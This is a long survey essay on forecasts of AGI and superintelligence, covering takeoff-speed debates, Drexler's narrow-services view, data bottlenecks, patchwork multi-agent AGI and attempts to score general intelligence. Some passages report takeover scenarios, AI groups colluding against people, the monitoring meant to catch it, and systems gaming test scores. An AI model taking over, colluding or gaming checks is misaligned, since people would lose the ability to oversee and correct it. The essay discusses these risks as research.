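Yudkowsky agrees with much of this, including that regulation and habit will keep useful AI out of the economy for years. The disagreement is over whether AI needs anyone's permission to have a large effect. A medical product does, but an AI that improves other AI inside the company that built it needs only that company's consent, and an AI that escapes human control needs nobody's. The history of electricity is good evidence about products but poor evidence about the last two cases, because electricity could not do research or pursue a goal.

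### The debate in 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that most disagreement about AI's dangers is now about what happens after AGI, because even many sceptics expect AGI soon. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in those fields.

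People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries of progress could follow within months or even days. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, AI first has to automate factories and chip-making as well as research, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI may only keep growth in the richest economies at 2 percent a year or raise it to 2.5 percent, which would double output in 28 years instead of 35. Christiano expects gradual progress, but the speed of change he predicts is much closer to Yudkowsky's forecast than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

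The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones, who accept that AI's abilities are growing rapidly. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that their best arguments concern only speed and scale. These arguments may show that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be more uneven, or that society will take longer to change, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. Williams finds none of them conclusive, and so thinks that even sceptics should give the faster forecasts a lot of weight in collective decisions.

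Williams adds that the sceptics' forecasting record is poor. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This counts against people who expected AI's abilities to improve slowly, but less against those who expected slow adoption, since AI can reach that score without businesses changing how they work.

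Better evidence for the slow view comes from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements of task length. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

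A factor of 33 is about five doublings. According to Williams, the length of tasks AI can complete in METR's tests has lately doubled every three to four months. If AI's performance on real work improved at the same pace, it would lag the tests by only 15 to 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, so the delay could be much longer. These companies are also among the best placed to use AI, and if even they find real work this much harder for AI than the tests, other businesses will probably struggle more.

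The two camps' forecasts have nevertheless moved closer together. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20 percent. Both think this is likely enough that the world needs a plan for it.

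### Continuous and dangerous

Christiano himself now gives some of the more alarming warnings about AI. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he said the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. In a Toronto lecture that November, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

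In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026). His reasons do not require a sudden jump in capabilities. The main one is that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research. He thinks slowing down would be hard because the companies' security is weak. If a laboratory held back a dangerous model, the model might be stolen, and the laboratory's own risk assessments might not detect the problem in time.

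A continuous path was supposed to provide warning, and Christiano says it has. He told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. Warning helps only if somebody can act on it. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he sees very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". Mowshowitz (2026) also highlights that remark in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, and comments that, apart from its timing, this is close to the future Christiano might have described ten years ago.

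The result of the output-doubling test depends on timing. After three years of about 3 percent growth, world output would have to grow by 83 percent in the final year to double over the four years to November 2027. If superintelligence arrives by then and output then doubles within a year, Christiano's 2018 prediction will have failed. It could still come true if factories, power plants and regulators delay the economic effects for several years, long enough for a four-year doubling to come first.

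## The case that narrow systems come first

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed that superhuman ability would arrive as a growing range of separate services, with no general machine needed at any stage. He thought the idea of superintelligence as a single machine with one level of ability was out of date. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's seed AI are both single machines, and Davidson's model ranks every AI on one scale of ability.

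### Comprehensive AI Services

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for someone within limits on time and resources, such as translating a book or designing an engine. Comprehensive AI Services is his name for a collection of such systems that grows until it covers practically everything people want done. One of the services is developing new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system does, AI systems interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test a product, and monitor it in use. The collection can therefore acquire almost any skill, though no system in it has them all. In his 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that "comprehensive" has the same role in the name as "general" has in AGI.

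A collection of narrow systems needs a way to match requests to systems. Drexler suggests representing each task as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. A request would go to the nearest service or, if no suitable service is near, to the services that develop new ones.

Drexler thinks the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. We call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts because they can solve hard problems. AI developers can separate the two by training a system and then freezing it. Drexler finds a general learning method plausible, but he doubts that one system could learn everything, partly because nobody could say what to reward it for across organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis.

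Translation is his favourite example. A system translates better if it understands history, chemistry and human motives, so a superhuman translator might know a great deal about the world. But it only turns one text into another and needs no plans of its own.

Progress could still be fast. Drexler calls the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over those of AI researchers, and by 2018 it already outperformed people at designing some parts of neural networks. AI technology as a whole can improve this way without any machine rewriting itself. AI research could therefore cross the feedback threshold while every system involved is still narrow. Superintelligent agents might follow, but superhuman security services would already exist to contain them.

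### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. By 2023 one general model, GPT-4, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to do these tasks. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and that people would probably build them, but he still saw no good reason to prefer them. Developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with extra training or instructions, which tends to make it cheaper and more reliable.

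Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sums up this position as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". It describes how people could run a large project with superhuman AI. Several models would propose competing plans, and people would choose among them with help from AI critics. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks while others monitored the results. Human organisations already work this way, and they reached the Moon without anyone understanding the whole project.

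The revision keeps Drexler's design but gives up much of his original forecast. A general-purpose model doing a narrow job is still a general system, because its owner can give it another job. The revised position is mainly a claim about how people could organise AI, and they may choose to organise it differently.

### Why specialists might still perform best

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two co-authors expect a system that concentrates on one field to outperform one with equal resources that covers many. They argue that protein folding and laundry folding, for example, should be done by different systems. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but the tasks can also compete for the network's capacity, which lowers performance.

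AI researchers often argue against specialized systems by citing the "bitter lesson" that methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and LeCun accept the lesson and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think a system will still predict how proteins fold better if it trains only on proteins.

The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. The theorem gives the argument only limited support, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. The paper also counts as specialised any model that sends each input to a particular part of its own network. By that standard, a single chatbot could be a collection of specialists, so the argument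 would not predict separate products.

Goldfeder and LeCun propose a goal that is itself quite general. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system might have few skills at a given time and still be able to learn whichever ones it needed.

### Reed's argument from practice and data

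Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, thinks that how fast AI learns a field will depend on its access to that field (*The Goodhart Singularity*, 2026). He grants that AI may soon automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible. But he doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. He argues that most skills need practice, and that these researchers would have nothing to practise on.

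His evidence is the way developers now add skills to models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each task needs an "environment", a simulated setting with automatic scoring. Reed reports that Mechanize, a company that makes environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a leading model. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of such companies, which teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thinks this approach would make no sense if AI were about to learn as people do. If skills arrive one at a time, it is unclear why jaggedness should end once AI does its own research.

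The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It agrees that what models learn by reinforcement still seems to transfer poorly to other tasks, but it distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both. The transformer was first designed for text and now handles images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. On this view, automated researchers would need to find one much better way of learning rather than master every field in advance.

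This is a good answer to the evidence from today's models, but it doesn't remove the need for practice, since AlphaZero had to play each game an enormous number of times. Reed thinks that the necessary data do not exist for most jobs. If so, learning more from each example won't help with those jobs. The internet is full of advice about negotiation, for example, but has few step-by-step records of real negotiations. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because code is the work itself and the internet has vast amounts of it.

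Forethought responds that people could create the data quickly. If 1,000 workers in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in every job. That would be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a person. Companies may refuse to share the knowledge that sets them apart from competitors, but an AI developer could pay them very well or train a model that only they could use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion in AI research.

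Reed and Forethought agree that much of the data must come from outside the data centre, but Reed expects this to take longer. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings to begin would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such delays could add up to several years. How long it takes depends on how much data the new learning methods need, which nobody knows.

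AI might instead generate its own practice. This works in mathematics, where a model can invent problems and keep only the solutions that pass a check. Reed doubts that it works for jobs without such a check, because the automated researchers could not tell whether their simulation was any good. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a common test. Reed invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An isolated AI could keep raising its test scores without getting better at the real work.

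He adds a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want only through what they do, so before a product is on the market the information doesn't exist anywhere, and even a perfect simulator could not supply it. This seems right, but human newcomers also lack the information and learn it on the job. A new superintelligence would likewise start out ignorant of many things, but it might still learn them quickly.

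A better learning method might be testable without access to every field. Forethought suggests developing it on mathematics and code, then trying it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, accounting software and government computer systems. A method that worked on all of these would probably work for a physical or commercial job too. Transformer cites self-driving cars as a warning, because their developers also relied on repeated trial and improvement, but the process took decades because safety limited the speed of each round.

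Results since May 2026 are mixed. Naam found that AI does far worse in daily work at OpenAI and Google than on tests, which supports Reed's distrust of test scores. But these companies have complete access to their own work, so access alone has not closed the gap. The proof about the equations of fluid flow is evidence against the idea that AI needs human examples of a task before it can surpass people, though it comes from a field where a computer can check the answer. Neither result shows whether a method developed in a data centre could learn an unfamiliar trade from a few months of recordings.

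If Reed is right, AI companies would have to win one industry after another, perhaps by running businesses in them, and organisations with unusual data would have more power than they realise. The AI could still be a single general-purpose model that becomes superhuman in one field at a time, so Reed's argument supports a weaker claim than that narrow systems come first.

Fields might also change at different times because some technologies are harder to develop than others. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but says that very few people have studied how hard particular inventions would be. It proposes choosing a technology, assuming a certain number and speed of AI workers, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. The only public example Epoch AI found is by Damon Binder,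 who designed a simple solar power system that abundant robots could build and calculated that it could double in size within weeks.

### Choosing the narrow path

Some people want narrow systems to come first, whether or not that would happen by itself. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He proposed building "tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three, and strictly limiting systems that have all three. AlphaFold is clearly a tool in this sense, but the category also includes a knowledgeable general assistant that doesn't act by itself, so it is wider than narrow systems.

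In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence". He used the term for very capable systems that serve people, stay within limits and mostly address particular problems. One of his main examples was medical diagnosis.

Neither plan stops others from building a general agent. Unless governments impose limits on everyone, as Aguirre wants, narrow systems also have to be competitive.

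### One general model or many specialists

A developer can pay to train a general model once and sell it to every industry, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that the most capable models are far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. The paper adds that even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less.

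A specialist that saves a little money per use is worth building only if the task is common enough. Suppose one costs a million dollars to develop and saves a company one cent per use. It pays for itself after 100 million uses, which is realistic for transcribing phone calls but not for drafting an unusual contract. If the price of using both kinds of model falls to a quarter of its current level, the saving shrinks to a quarter of a cent and the specialist needs 400 million uses. But AI that automates development, as Drexler expects, would make specialists cheaper to build. The likely result is specialists for a limited number of very common or valuable tasks and general models for the rest.

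### Whether agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the standard case against tool AI in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, so an agent that acts on its own is faster and cheaper. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. Competition would then push developers to turn their tools into agents.

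Drexler agrees that many services should be agents, starting with self-driving cars, but wants each to have a limited task. He expects people to keep making the large decisions, because these unfold slowly and leaders do not want to give up power. In his example, a military commander could let AI handle tactics at machine speed but ask it for several strategies to choose from, each with a different balance between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion.

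Drexler's answer is convincing when there is time to deliberate. But if an agent takes one minute for each step and a person takes nine to approve it, removing the approval makes the work ten times as fast. The AI translation of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks averaged more than 35,000 lines a day, too many for any one person to check closely. People will probably respond by approving larger pieces of work less often, so the limited tasks will grow.

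Branwen's argument weakens Aguirre's proposal more than it weakens the idea that narrow systems come first, because an agent can still be narrow, as a self-driving car is. Competition may favor autonomy in every field without favoring a single system that works in all of them.

### When the services add up to one system

A large enough collection of narrow systems might behave like a general one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a report that no agent could have produced alone. If such groups could handle a wide enough range of tasks, they would together meet a definition of AGI that none of their members met.

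Patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, because skills could accumulate slowly as more agents join the network. But Tomašev and colleagues also think the change could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks and choosing agents. The network would then cross a capability threshold without any improvement in the agents themselves. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) derives a similar result from a mathematical model of agents that settle into complementary roles, such as coder and reviewer. Better communication between the agents can be enough to cause the transition, which tests of individual agents would not detect.

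Genewein and colleagues extend the idea to superintelligence, which could emerge from a network of specialised AGI agents, such as a fully automated corporation. Such a group might have goals that none of its members has, which challenges Drexler's hope that limiting each system's tasks keeps the whole group safe. His answer in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is to give systems opposing roles, as competitors, critics and monitors, so that they have little opportunity to collude against people. But somebody has to design that arrangement, and nobody may be in a position to do so in an open market where agents from many companies hire one another.

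Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups as well as single agents. They would track the hardest tasks the most capable groups can complete, and watch for agents that form stable clusters and exchange large amounts of information. They think that if general ability grows gradually across the network, monitors may have to follow its trend as well as check whether it has passed a fixed threshold.

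## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Anyone who claims that AI has passed a threshold of general ability needs some way to combine its abilities into one measure. On a single task such as chess, a program's rating can be compared directly with the world champion's. But if a system is superhuman at mathematics and worse than most people at visual puzzles, whether it is above human level overall depends on how much weight each ability gets. The size of any jump from one system to the next also depends on those weights. They matter less for the feedback threshold, which depends mainly on ability at AI research.

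### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that nobody can build a scale of general intelligence without arbitrary choices. They argue against the "linear model", which places every mind on a line, with narrow systems below people and superintelligence above them. To place a system on this line, somebody has to list the kinds of task that matter, weight them, measure performance on each and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think many ways of doing this are about equally plausible but would give very different answers.

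Two systems and two tasks are enough to illustrate the problem.

| System | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 48 |
| Y | 60 | 50 | 55 | 53 |

X has the higher average when the two tasks are weighted equally, but Y does when task 1's weight falls below 0.4. Nothing in the scores justifies choosing a weight above 0.4 over one below it. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits task 2 into two skills, and each system's score on both skills is the same as its score on task 2, three equal weights give X an average of 50 and Y an average of 53.

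People usually settle such questions by asking which tasks matter to humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this makes humans the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea. Even among human abilities, it is unclear whether seeing objects in a cluttered room, which takes very complex processing, should count toward the same total as solving verbal puzzles.

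The paper builds on work by another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who describes AI systems with superhuman strengths and serious weaknesses as "savant" systems. She includes chatbots, which have a much wider range of abilities than a chess program but can fail at tasks as simple as counting. The name comes from savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find that idea deeply problematic. Schneider points out that AI could become superintelligent without first being humanlike. A chatbot that lost all its weaknesses would still have to be "dumbed down" to match a normal person. People waiting for humanlike AI as a warning of superintelligence might therefore never get that warning.

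Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this unfamiliar mixture of abilities "strange intelligence", and they think it should change how people interpret test results. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel an image by altering it in ways no person would notice. Such errors don't prove critics' claim that the classifier understands nothing, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack general intelligence. A language model's high score on an IQ test is also poor evidence of broad ability, even if such scores correlate with other abilities in humans.

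They also predict that AI with lasting weaknesses is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, because AI is built so differently from a brain that people will probably keep some advantages. This prediction doesn't follow from the argument about weights. People may keep some advantages for a while, but developers can work on any weakness they notice, and a different design doesn't guarantee that one will remain.

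*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar case mathematically. In Majumdar's framework, a claim that a system is an AGI must specify a set of tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure success, and how much computing power, time and other resources the system may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined rather than false. The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer qualifies as an AGI.

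How serious that result is depends on what counts as a small change. If a tester replaces one percent of the tasks, a system's average success rate can fall by at most one percentage point, such as from 80 percent to 79, so only a system just above the threshold could fall below it. If the tester instead replaces every task with a very similar one, the system could fail at all of them, just as an image classifier can fail on slightly altered images.

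### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to choose the weights on principle. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns this into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent, which may be a program or a person, and Υ(*π*) is its score. An environment *μ* is anything the agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a game or a puzzle. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

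The weight, 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits them just as well and gives 58.

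Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats them, scores higher. The formula therefore distinguishes narrow from general ability without mentioning people. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment.

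A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing machines alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This hardly matters for most uses of *K*, but in the Legg-Hutter score the length is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

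Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how much the choice of reference machine matters. They proved that changing the machine can bring AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, arbitrarily close to the minimum, and can bring any agent that a computer can run, however simple, arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts most of the weight on an environment that stops giving rewards once an agent departs from a certain routine, so the best strategy is to follow that routine, however pointless it is. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment.

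These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter suggested requiring a simple one, such as the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But according to Leike and Hutter, there is no agreement on which machine is the natural choice.

Even with a natural machine, the weights would be questionable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the entire score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems fair if the aim is to predict AI's effects on the world. Medicine and business are complicated and take longer to describe, but that doesn't make ability in them less important.

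The formula is therefore one of many possible weightings, though a principled one. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use it only as an informal guide. They accept that it could be limited to tasks that interest humans now or in the future, but someone would then have to choose those tasks. They also treat intelligence on this scale as a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence need no exact positions, so even the most principled scale available has no natural line where general intelligence begins.

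### When the weights stop mattering

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from their book's online supplement, they argue that this doesn't protect us from superintelligence. Animal intelligence has many dimensions too, and there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open between AI and people.

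Extending the two-task example shows why they have a point. Suppose a system Z scores 95 on task 1 and 60 on task 2. It beats X and Y at both, so it ranks first whatever the weights. A superintelligence would be in nearly the same position. One that led people by 40 points in each of 17 domains and trailed them by 10 in each of three others would rank below people only if those three carried more than 80 percent of the total weight.

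Arbitrary weights matter mainly when each of the systems being compared is better at something. That is now true of AI and people, so the dispute over whether AGI has arrived may have no correct answer, but a real superintelligence could be easy to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of humans with chimpanzees doesn't show that AI would cross the gap to superintelligence in one step. No living species lies between humans and chimpanzees, whereas developers may release dozens of models between one that is roughly at human level and one that is far beyond it.

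### Measuring jaggedness

If a single total leaves out too much information, researchers can measure how uneven a system's abilities are. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index for this. For each task, researchers subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result, called a z-score, is 0 for average human performance and about 2 for the top few percent. The index limits z-scores to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one very high score can't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks.

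They illustrate it with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | AIME 2025 score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

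The newer model does better on both tests, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and leave measuring real models to later work.

Results from two tasks are weak evidence about AI in general. With only two, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, and another pair of tests could have shown jaggedness rising. The human averages also come from different groups, since the mathematics score compares the model with people skilled at such competitions. Both tests also have a maximum score. Gemini 3 Pro already has 14.25 of the 15 points in mathematics, so its score can hardly rise. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of only 0.47, even if it were vastly better at mathematics than at puzzles.

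A longer list of tasks would help, but someone has to choose the tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty cognitive abilities, of practical skills, and of the tasks people use AI for. One official American list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. These lists would give very different weights to reasoning and office work, for example, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to measures of unevenness as well as to totals.

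The index also measures only how uneven a model's abilities are relative to people's. A model equally far below the human average at everything would score 0, and so would one equally far above it. Judging whether a system is close to superintelligence would require its scores on every ability, especially the lowest.

### A score out of 100 for AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores two AI models on ten broad abilities and reports both a score for each ability and a total. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

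| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability on the list, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives some value to the abilities on which it improved. How close it is to AGI is much less certain. It would score 97 percent if only knowledge, language and mathematics counted, but 30 percent if only the two kinds of long-term memory, working memory, vision and speed did.

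Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. In their example, a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and its high total would hide how little it could do. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. In an average, however, a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. The average could therefore rise steadily to 90 while the system remained unable to hold most jobs, and adding the missing ability could then produce an impact threshold without a jump in the total.

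Developers can also work around a model's weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that a model with no long-term memory can reread a very long record of its earlier work, though they consider this inefficient and unsuited to tasks that last for weeks. Such workarounds can change scores substantially. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra got 62.7 percent with the standard testing software and 99.9 percent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, so even on a single test, a model's score depends on the software used to run it.

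### One factor behind many tests

Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and many use statistics to address it. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests. If AI systems' abilities were similarly correlated, the choice of weights would matter less, because most reasonable weightings would rank the systems in nearly the same order.

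The usual method is to make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard test for AI). Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variance (the differences among the models) as possible. With five unrelated benchmarks and a large sample of models, the best sum would capture little more than 20 percent. If it captures 90 percent, a single number for each model is almost enough to reconstruct the table. Factor analysis, a related method, estimates what the tests share and what is specific to each.

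Early results conflicted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three related factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A study by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant aspects of intelligence.

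Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used widely reported benchmarks, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also looked at how the factor changed over time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number.

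| Study | Models | Tests | Variance captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |

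In human studies the figure is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer. The human and AI figures aren't comparable, because they depend on the method and on how varied the tests are, so the higher figure for AI doesn't show that it has more general intelligence than people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

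One large factor doesn't rule out smaller ones. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70 percent of the variance, but that up to three factors are larger than random data would produce. The method in *AI Cartography* (2026) divides the variance in each answer between a general factor and one specific to the benchmark. This requires assuming that the factors are unrelated, which the paper describes as unlikely.

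Progress over time also inflates the figures. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary rise together, although neither causes the other. Early AI models were bad at nearly everything and later ones are good at most things, so a sample that spans several years will show a strong general factor even if each ability improved for its own reasons. Epoch AI found that the typical correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.73, and it gives this warning about its own finding. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for those of different kinds.

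Krakauer reduced the problem by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the largest factor captured 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer interprets the drop as growing specialisation, but the earlier period has eight models and the later one only four. With four models, the largest factor must capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. The benchmarks were also becoming too easy. When every model gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly chance, and correlations fall whether or not the models have specialised.

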